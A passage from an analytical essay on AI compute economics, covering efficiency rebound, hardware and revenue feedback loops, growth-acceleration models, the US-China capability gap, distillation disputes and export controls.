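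Where the power supply is already the limit, total energy use cannot rise, but ε still determines whether the shortage eases. Suppose users want 20% more power than the grid can deliver. After A doubles, they want 15% less than the grid can deliver if ε is 0.5, but 70% more if ε is 1.5. In the second case the shortage gets worse, even though the same power now does twice as much work.

Better methods cause a larger rebound than chips that use less power. A better method saves chips as well as electricity, so it can halve the price of AI work. In the one-gigawatt example, electricity makes up only about 9% of the cost, so halving the electricity each chip needs would cut the price by 4%. At ε = 1.5, demand would then rise by 7%, and energy use would fall by 46%. This applies only where power is plentiful. Where power limits how many chips can run, owners would use the saved electricity to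 switch on idle ones.

### What is the elasticity for AI?

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of ε for AI. Spencer and Singh discuss the Jevons paradox without giving a number. They do report that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If cheaper AI work were the only reason for the rise, then

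10^(ε−1) = 1.5, so ε ≈ 1.18

This calculation is too crude to put in a model. AI also became more capable and better known in 2025, which would have raised demand at any price, so the true ε could be below 1. But shortages of chips and power left some demand unmet, which would make the calculated ε too low.

Simple questions to chatbots explain little of the growth. Google reported that the energy used by a typical text prompt to its Gemini model fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. Even at 1 watt-hour each, ten billion prompts a day would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity. Video generation and AI agents can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request, and falling costs have helped make them affordable. Economists who measure elasticity from chatbot prompts might therefore miss most of the rebound.

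The IEA's projections show how much the assumed value of ε matters. In its High Efficiency Case, data centres use 868 TWh in 2030, about 8% less than the 945 TWh in its central projection. This case assumes the same demand for AI as the central projection, which amounts to setting ε at zero for the extra efficiency. If ε were 1.5, the same improvement would raise electricity use by about 4%.

In the 2010s demand for digital services grew rapidly, but data centres' electricity use rose much more slowly. Mytton attributes this to better equipment, fuller use of servers, lower PUE and the move from companies' own server rooms to large cloud data centres. The big AI companies already use modern data centres, so they cannot make most of those savings again. Better AI methods can save electricity separately, but they do not solve the rebound problem.

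### Why rivals spend the savings

For training, competition may affect compute use more than price does. Suppose two countries both learn a method that doubles A. If the leader halves its compute to save power and the follower does not, the leader's effective compute stays the same while the follower's doubles. This halves the ratio between them, shrinking the leader's log gap by ln 2, or about 0.69. The leader can preserve the gap by keeping all its chips running. A developer that spends a fixed budget on training regardless of efficiency behaves as if ε were 1, and one that raises its budget because each dollar now achieves more behaves as if ε were above 1.

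In early 2025, Rhodium Group predicted that developers outside China would use the techniques behind DeepSeek's efficient models to build bigger models, without cutting their compute budgets. The trend since then fits this prediction. Ostrovsky finds that growth in model size outweighs the savings from better software and chips, and that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

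*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a developer choosing a capability level x, which requires energy k × x^(1+α), where k is the energy used per unit of compute and α sets how steeply the need for compute rises with capability. If the market value of capability grows at least as fast as this energy requirement, the developer has a strong incentive to push to the frontier, even on fossil power. If value grows more slowly, energy costs limit how far the developer goes. Cheaper electricity can then increase demand for compute by making the next step in capability worth paying for.

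Gui and Dai think that value may be growing fast enough near today's frontier. They also find that the effect of competition depends on the size of the market. In a moderate-sized market, rivals reduce each other's profits and become more careful about energy. In a large market, profits stay high enough for both to push to the frontier. The developers in their model care only about profit. A government that also valued a military or political lead would be less inclined to save power, whatever the commercial value of the extra capability.

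## Do better methods lead to more chips and power?

Better methods let a country do more with the chips it has, and they can also help it get more chips. AI can help engineers design chips, help builders finish factories and data centres sooner, and earn money that pays for chips and the power to run them. More chips then allow more experiments, which lead to better methods. These feedback loops are slower than the research loop because each includes a step where people must manufacture or build something.

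### Designing chips with AI

Google has published the best-known measurements. Its AlphaChip system decides where to place the large blocks of a chip, a job that used to take engineers months. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Google then used it on its own AI chips, called TPUs. AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with 3.2% less wire than human layouts, and 25 blocks of the later Trillium chip with 6.2% less. Shorter wires reduce signal delays and power use, but cutting wire length by 6% does not make a chip 6% faster.

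Other researchers dispute how good AlphaChip is. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) found in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that older methods and commercial software often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that Cheng's team had not pretrained AlphaChip and had used far less compute.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, uses a language model to propose changes to code and automatic tests to select the good ones. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to schedule jobs in the company's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and had cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, though Google's ordinary design tools found the same saving at a later stage.

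The first two savings come from software, but they have the same effect as having slightly more chips. If methods improve threefold a year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress. These cases show that the design loop exists, but its strength depends on how often AI can find such savings.

Chip research appears to have been very productive in the past. In his 2023 model of AI takeoff, published by the American grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. For software, the figure is only about 1.25. The hardware figure matches Jones's β of about 0.2 for transistor density (1 / 0.2 = 5), but this is weak confirmation because both describe the same industry's past.

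The returns arrive slowly, partly because new research adds to a large stock of old research. Davidson considers a case in which the annual growth rate of spending on hardware research jumps from 5% to 17%. Cumulative spending still grows by less than 10% a year for about eight years, so growth in computing power per dollar speeds up only gradually. AI that doubled the amount of research done each year would produce about the same speedup immediately.

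A better design helps only newly bought chips, so its effect also depends on how fast a country's stock of chips grows. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, chips less than a year old make up about 70% of its computing power, so a 10% improvement reaches most of the stock within a year. If the stock grows 1.35-fold a year, the share is only about 26%, ignoring replacements for scrapped chips. An embargo that slows a country's purchases therefore also reduces how much it gains from better chip designs.

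### Waiting for factories and data centres

A semiconductor factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to a 2021 estimate cited in *GATE*. Data centres vary more. xAI's 140 MW site took 122 days, while Epoch AI reported in 2025 that sites of a gigawatt or more can take two years or less. A grid connection can take longer than a factory or a data centre.

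Evidence that AI has shortened any of these times is hard to find. AI could plausibly speed up the paperwork, such as engineering drawings, permit applications and equipment orders. It could do much less to shorten the time concrete takes to set or the wait for back-ordered machines. If paperwork takes up 40% of a two-year project and AI halves that time, the project would take 1.6 years.

A simple equation shows what such a change is worth. Suppose that for each dollar's worth of chips in service, their owners spend r dollars a year on more chips, which start work τ years later. Owners scrap a fraction δ of the stock each year. The stock eventually grows at the rate g that satisfies

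g + δ = r × e^(−gτ)

The table takes r = 1 and δ = 0.3, which is the yearly depreciation that *GATE* uses for computing hardware.

| Delay (τ) | Yearly growth of the chip stock | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0-fold | 1,100-fold |
| 1 year | 1.47-fold | 46-fold |
| 2 years | 1.32-fold | 16-fold |
| 5 years | 1.17-fold | 4.8-fold |

For the first τ years after a jump in spending, the loop adds nothing, because only the chips already on order arrive. After that, the stock grows as long as r is larger than δ, however long the delay. Delay therefore weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. In this example, delay also slows growth permanently, and cutting it from 2 years to 1.6 raises yearly growth from 32% to 36%.

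Delay also limits how fast a loop can accelerate. Some models of AI-led growth reach infinity at a finite date. A fixed wait in every turn of the loop prevents this, because the chips that arrive this year depend on decisions made τ years ago. Growth can still speed up from one round of building to the next. This limit does not apply to a research loop that runs on existing chips, because it does not have to wait for new ones.

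A loop with a two-year delay can complete only two full cycles in a five-year forecast, so a modeller can often treat the supply of chips as given and lose little accuracy. Leaving the loop out of a fifteen-year forecast would be a serious mistake.

### Paying for chips with AI revenue

The revenue loop has the most visible numbers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026), an article on the company's securities filing. In the filing, Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

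These commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Spencer and Singh's figures imply a capital cost of about $45 billion per gigawatt, so the commitments would pay for about 20 GW of AI data centres. The actual capacity would be lower, because some of the money will go on electricity, other running costs and the profits of the companies that own the sites. For comparison, the United States had 52 GW of data centres of all kinds in 2025.

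Anthropic cannot be paying for this out of profits, since it made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes.) Investors and suppliers are relying on revenue they expect later. This speeds up the loop, because a company can order chips before it has earned the money for them, but it also makes the loop depend on their confidence. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Even the lower rate amounts to 4.7-fold growth a year, but a company that had planned its orders around the higher rate would have far too many chips.

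*GATE* has an optional setting in which the planner starts out unsure how much human work AI will ever be able to automate, and learns as automation proceeds. This uncertainty tends to reduce or delay investment.

AI revenue is also only one source of money for chips. Google, Amazon and Meta are among the largest buyers of AI chips, and they can pay with earnings from advertising, online shopping and older cloud services. Hopes about AI may influence their purchases, but counting those purchases as funded by AI revenue would overstate how strongly AI earnings lead to more chips.

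How much computing power the money buys depends on how fast chipmakers can expand. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year, because it was still small compared with new sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate. With λ/β at 0.5, methods would then improve 1.6-fold a year in the long run instead of 1.8-fold.

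Most of this growth seems to come from spending. Computing power per dollar has improved about 1.3-fold a year, which implies that spending has grown about 1.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for less than a third of the total growth. This split is rough because the 1.3-fold figure comes from an older trend and chip prices include the seller's profit. If AI doubled the pace of chip improvement and spending grew as before, the computing power sold would grow about 3.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

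Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in a year, far faster than the supply of chips. One company can grow faster than the chip supply by buying a larger share of it, but the whole industry cannot. In the short run, extra revenue mostly raises prices or moves chips between buyers. Anthropic mainly blamed its operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, as one would expect when spending grows faster than supply. Chipmakers do eventually respond to higher prices by building factories.

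The revenue loop may also respond less to better methods than the research loop does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Better methods could quickly improve the narrow capabilities while improving the broad ones much less. AI research would then speed up with little extra revenue to pay for chips.

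### How models represent hardware

Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to put these channels together. It calculates effective compute in the largest training run as

effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

As this total grows, AI automates a larger share of tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, which makes all three factors grow faster. The model has no simple threshold for acceleration. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, going from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them takes about 12 years with human investment alone and 5 years once AI helps.

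In this model, the revenue channel depends on the size of the whole economy. If AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. Limited supplies of machines and equipment restrict the gains. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers without more capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

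Davidson's model includes a delay of about a year between hardware research and the production of better chips. This is an average over improvements that need new factories and improvements that do not. After that, manufacturers need months or years to make enough of the new chips to affect the world's total. The model leaves out the time companies take to deploy new AI systems.

Some of the growth rates it assumes now look too low. Davidson guessed, partly from how fast factories expanded munitions production in wartime, that worldwide spending on compute would double every three years once investors recognised AI's potential. Computing power per dollar would also double about every three years at first, so the amount of new compute would grow 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips is 2.5-fold a year. One likely reason for the faster growth is that chipmakers could move existing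 production lines from other products to AI, which is faster than building new ones.

*GATE* handles construction time differently. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs more per chip, and *GATE* has no fixed wait. If x is the computing power added in a year, as a multiple of the existing stock, the cost compared with a world without bottlenecks is

cost multiple = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

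where a sets how soon the bottlenecks appear and χ how steeply costs rise. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2, because chip factories take so long to build and depend on specialised equipment. With illustrative values of a = 1 year and χ = 3, a buyer who adds 30% to the stock in a year pays 1.3 times the normal price. Doubling the stock costs 2.3 times as much per chip, and quadrupling it costs 7 times as much.

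This describes years of steady expansion reasonably well. It works less well for a sudden shock, because in *GATE* a buyer with enough money can always get the chips immediately. A model of an embargo or the bombing of a factory would need a delay that money can't remove.

Growth in *GATE* accelerates while AI takes over more tasks. Automation begins to rise once effective compute passes a threshold, and higher output then pays for more compute, which automates further tasks. Once AI can do every task, growth tends towards a steady rate, because output then depends mainly on things that people can keep accumulating. Research in *GATE* depends on money and does not speed up when AI does the work of researchers, so the model leaves out one possible source of further acceleration. Its ultimate limit on hardware is the heat that computers give off. That limit is equivalent to nearly seven quadrillion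 H100 chips, so it hardly matters for a rivalry in this century.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. Progress accelerates if each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last, and they think each loop could cause this on its own. They expect the two hardware loops to start more gradually than the software loop because of delays in developing and producing chips, but to become very fast later. The hardware loops could also continue after software had reached its limits.

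Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give a general condition for growth to accelerate across linked sectors. In their model, research in one sector can make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, even when no single loop is strong enough by itself.

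Two equations show how this can happen. Suppose that experimental compute is a fixed share of physical compute C, so methods follow the Jones law, and that a fixed share of AI revenue buys new chips. Revenue rises by v% when effective compute rises by 1%:

dA/dt ∝ C^λ × A^(1−β)

dC/dt ∝ (C × A)^v

If β is above 0 and v is below 1, each process slows down on its own. Methods stall without more chips, and chip purchases lose pace without better methods. Together they accelerate if

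v > β / (λ + β)

With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the threshold for v is 0.67. If λ/β is 1, the threshold falls to 0.5. The equations include no AI researchers, so this acceleration needs only customers who pay for better AI. It is not self-sustaining, though, because it relies on a growing supply of chips.

Nobody has measured v well. If Anthropic's effective compute had grown tenfold in a year (3.3-fold from chips and threefold from methods), its 12-fold growth in revenue would put v slightly above 1. But much of that revenue came from people using AI for the first time, and some may have come from customers who switched from competitors, and neither source can last. As AI takes up a larger part of the economy, its revenue cannot keep growing much faster than everything else, so v should fall.

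In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Their condition for infinite growth depends on the strength of the feedback loops and does not include delays, but delays greatly affect the date. If each new generation of chips needs a factory that takes two years to build, six years leaves time for only three generations.

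Sytsma applies the revenue loop to two rival economies. The gains from using AI pay for infrastructure, which can widen one economy's lead even if AI never improves its own methods. To account for delay, Sytsma compares cases where investment adjusts quickly with cases where it adjusts slowly. Sytsma also varies whether hardware limits how widely each economy can use AI.

### Which loops stay inside a country

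A national model also has to account for who gets the chips. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and memory largely from South Korea. If American AI improved a production line in Taiwan, it would increase the supply for every customer TSMC can sell to.

Suppose such an improvement raises world chip output by 10%. If two rivals each keep their share, both get 10% more chips and the log gap between them stays the same. If export controls exclude one of them from the extra chips, the gap grows by ln 1.1, or about 0.1. The design loop therefore favours a country only to the extent that the country controls who can buy the resulting chips.

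Export controls restrict China's access to foreign chips and to the machines for making them, so more of its hardware loop runs through domestic companies. A Chinese AI system that improves a Chinese chip design helps China and hardly anyone else, but Chinese factories have to make the chips with less advanced equipment. A Chinese developer with rising revenue can buy more domestic chips but cannot order freely from the world's best supplier, so an extra dollar probably buys less computing power than it would in America.

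Construction is the most local of the three channels, because data centres and the power lines that feed them have fixed locations. But location and control can differ, as when American companies build data centres abroad or a Chinese company rents computing power in another country. A modeller should therefore count chips by who can use them as well as by where they are.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think that acceleration through software alone would be more likely to concentrate power in one country or company. If acceleration also depended on chip technology and production, the benefits would spread across many countries and industries. One of those countries could still gain a lot of bargaining power by controlling a step that few others can perform. The Netherlands, for example, has no AI developer that rivals the leading American ones, but it could slow the hardware loop in every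 country that depends on ASML's machines.

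## How do methods spread from the leader to the follower?

Ideas cross borders more easily than chips do. A researcher can read about a method from another country, download a model built with it, train a new model on that model's answers, hire someone who worked on the method, or steal the code. A spillover is the part of one country's innovation that reaches another in these ways. The earlier calculations of the gap in methods assumed no spillovers, which made the follower look more isolated than it is.

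### Papers, open models, staff and theft

Published papers let anyone with enough chips use a method without discovering it themselves. The innovations that Barnett catalogued in Llama 3, an American model, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese one, all came from publicly available research. Ideas also spread in both directions through papers. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, credits China with 41% of top AI papers.

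Open models now spread more methods from China to the United States than the other way. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. China's commerce ministry said in July 2026 that many American companies had used Chinese models in their research and training. Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to these models.

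Staff carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Dan Wang writes in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, that Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay, talented colleagues and much better access to compute. He gives no numbers. If he is right, the movement of staff mostly helps the leader, partly because its chips attract researchers. Researchers who later return to China would take American know-how with them.

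Theft is the hardest channel to measure, because a successful thief has reason to hide it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for China's benefit, but one conviction gives little idea of how much other thieves have taken. The effect of a theft depends on what the thief takes. A copy of a model's parameters is a single finished product that will soon be out of date, while training code and records of experiments would also help with later models.

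### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the channel with the most evidence and the fiercest dispute. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because one expensive query can be useful many times.

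In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, described a much larger effort. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", switched automatically to another route when one was blocked, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

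The advisory gives little evidence that outsiders can check, and some of its dates are inconsistent. It lists twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after that period and eight months after R1's first release. Later versions of R1 and V3 could explain some of the other mismatches.

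China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, as Chen and Li report. Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private talks in July. An American official told Reuters that they defended distillation as standard and made no concrete commitments, but were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems.

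Sources also differ on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too.

Copied data probably plays a smaller role than the agencies suggest. Pretraining a leading model takes trillions of tokens, so billions of copied tokens cannot replace it. They are more useful in post-training, where a few thousand good examples can teach a skill. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 on July 16, so that data can only have affected the last weeks of training. Moonshot also still depends heavily on chips. It expects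 the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Distillation could still contribute a lot. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scores as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, but used about an eighth of the training compute. If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given score threefold a year, three months of progress would explain a factor of only 1.3, leaving a factor of about six. The advisory lists Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek distilled, and DeepSeek's total excludes the compute Anthropic used to train it. Distillation may therefore account for some of the remaining difference, and DeepSeek's own methods for the rest.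 A modeller who attributed all of it to DeepSeek's methods would overestimate DeepSeek's ability to advance without a stronger model to copy.

### How large is the gap now?

Estimates of the American lead in compute range from about sevenfold to fourteenfold. The higher figure compares compute by owner. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly five times as much as all Chinese companies together. The lower figure compares compute by location. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* adds up the peak speeds of 482 clusters in an Epoch AI dataset and puts 77.6% of the total in the United States and 10.8% in China, a ratio of 7.2. It includes only clusters whose location and performance are known. Wang also puts the lead at roughly sevenfold, without giving a method, and thinks the gap is widening.

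For capability, most researchers measure the gap in time, by asking how long ago the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is now. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that tests AI, uses a technique from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimated every θ and δ from 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks. It then compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by April 2026, with older American models. The closest match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI did the same for a newer Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

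To estimate how far Chinese models lag American ones, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on its capabilities index for each day and finds the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. A separate Epoch AI comparison covers open and closed models, as do *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzes 17 benchmarks. Open models are only a stand-in for Chinese ones, though the best open models are mostly Chinese.

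| What was compared | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | 2 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), all subjects | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 | CAISI |
| Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Recent open models, hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
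| Open models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of test. Developers can train on public benchmarks or similar material, and they choose which results to publish. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included private ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a maths contest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a private programming test they scored 44% and 78%. A test cannot show much of a gap when both models score near the maximum, as Fogelson and colleagues' work on measures with a ceiling would predict.

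This helps explain why Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Caixin Global gives the report's figure for the gap as 2.7%. A small difference in scores can still represent several months of progress.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the gap look smaller still. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. But a week later, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In November Wang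 put the American lead at six to nine months, again without giving a method. A reasonable estimate of the lead in late 2026 is four to nine months for general capability, and less on some tests. All of these comparisons use released models, so they leave out anything that companies on either side have not released.

### The spillover term

Let a be the log gap in methods between the leader and the follower. A simple equation for how it changes is

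da/dt = b − κa

Here b is the leader's advantage in its own innovation, meaning how much faster its methods would improve each year if neither country learned from the other. κ (kappa) is the rate at which the gap closes. The term κa grows with the gap because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. When a is large, copying outweighs the leader's advantage and the gap shrinks. When a is small, the gap grows. It settles where the two are equal:

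a = b / κ

Dividing this gap by the yearly growth of the leader's methods converts it into time. That growth is ln 3, or 1.10, if the methods improve threefold a year. The table uses b = 0.584 (0.3 × ln 7), which assumes that the leader has seven times the follower's chips and that each unit of log gap in chips adds 0.3 a year to the leader's advantage.

| κ | Gap in methods (b/κ) | Leader's methods better by | Follower behind by | Time to close half the distance to b/κ |
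|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 2.1-fold | 8 months | 10 months |
| 0.4 | 1.46 | 4.3-fold | 16 months | 21 months |

These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured κ, and nobody could infer it from the size of a steady gap, because doubling both b and κ leaves the gap unchanged. How fast the gap recovers after a disturbance would be more informative. For example, if the follower stole all the leader's methods, the gap would fall to zero and then grow back. With κ at 0.8, half of it would return within about ten months.

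In both rows, more than half of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Once the gap has settled, the follower's methods also improve threefold a year, or 1.10 in logarithms, and spillovers supply 0.584 of that. A higher κ doesn't increase this share, but it lets the follower receive the same spillovers with a smaller gap.

Too much copying could also weaken the follower's own research. The researchers in Shanghai who distilled o1 warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original innovation. Weaker research would raise b in the equation. If b rose from 0.584 to 0.8 with κ at 0.8, the follower would settle about 11 months behind instead of eight.

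κ also has to cover something other than copying. Under the Jones law the gap in methods levels off even without spillovers, because the follower is working on easier problems than the leader. The simple equation holds b constant, so κ must include that effect too. A modeller who adds a spillover term to the Jones law should therefore use a smaller κ, or the model will count the same catching up twice.

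The eight-month lag in the first row covers methods alone, so it can't be compared directly with CAISI's eight months, which measures capability and therefore depends on compute as well. With a sevenfold lead in chips and κ at 0.8, the log gap in effective compute is 1.95 from chips plus 0.73 from methods, or 2.68. If chips grow 3.3-fold a year and methods threefold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so the follower would be 14 months behind in effective compute. Even with equal methods it would be ten months behind.

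The measured gaps in capability are mostly shorter than that. Distillation is one possible reason, since it improves a model without adding to the follower's own compute. Chinese companies may also use a larger share of their chips for training, and the American total is split among several competing companies that also serve far more customers. The follower's methods may also be better than the equation implies.

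### Who gains when a method spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of a better method. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because it takes less compute. The performance effect is that a developer can reach a higher level with the same amount of compute. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to training data.

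Suppose a new capability takes 100 units of compute with today's methods. The leader has 70 units and the follower has 10, neither adds any more, and every improvement in methods reaches both at once. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the leader gets the capability after four months and the follower after 25. By then, the leader's 70 units do the work of 700 today, so it has moved well beyond that capability. Perfect spillovers eventually let the follower do everything the leader can do now, but the leader keeps its sevenfold advantage in effective compute.

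Which effect matters more depends on the use. In a contest between the two countries' best systems, such as attack against defence, the follower gains little by reaching last year's level. But an attacker who wants to break into a poorly defended company needs only a certain level of skill. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 broke through a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The task would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that this ability is no longer limited to a few closed models. The 21 months in the example are therefore also the time the leader has to prepare defences before the capability spreads.

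### Attempts to slow the spread

Restrictions on spillovers take effect slowly. The table starts from the settled eight-month gap and shows how far behind the follower would be if a new policy suddenly reduced κ.

| κ after the change | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no change) | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.4 | 11 months | 12 months | 15 months |
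| 0 | 14 months | 21 months | 40 months |

Secrecy is the simplest restriction. A company that stops publishing its methods and keeps its models closed blocks two of the channels, but its customers still see its models' answers. To limit distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their usage limits, and to share what they learn with one another. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That would make the copied data less useful, but honest customers who came under suspicion would get worse answers too. Secrecy can also slow the leader's own research, because American companies learn less from each other. Both b and κ would then fall, and the gap might not grow.

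Governments can also require licences for the models themselves. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The official concern was hacking, not distillation. A licence requirement like this can immediately stop sales to law-abiding foreign customers, which also cuts some of the revenue that pays for the leader's chips. It is less effective against companies that already use resellers to hide who they are.

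U.S. policymakers are also debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, according to Chow. Restrictions would mainly limit what American developers can learn from China. The equation cannot represent this loss well because it gives each country a single level of methods, but a country that is behind overall can still have techniques that the leader lacks.

China has begun to restrict its own AI exports. On October 16, 2026, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to that month's AsiaOne article *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases,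 and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

With those exemptions, the draft would leave open the channels through which most Chinese methods now reach other countries. It would mainly affect companies' unpublished methods and Chinese companies that want to run restricted models in data centres abroad. Its effect could grow if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models openly, because Beijing would then have a legal means of keeping the methods behind those models in the country.

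## Does a shortage of chips make a country more inventive?

Many people argue that American export controls backfired because Chinese laboratories that could not buy enough chips found methods that need fewer of them. The Jones law instead predicts that researchers with fewer chips will run fewer experiments and discover less. Both effects could be real, so modelers have to weigh one against the other.

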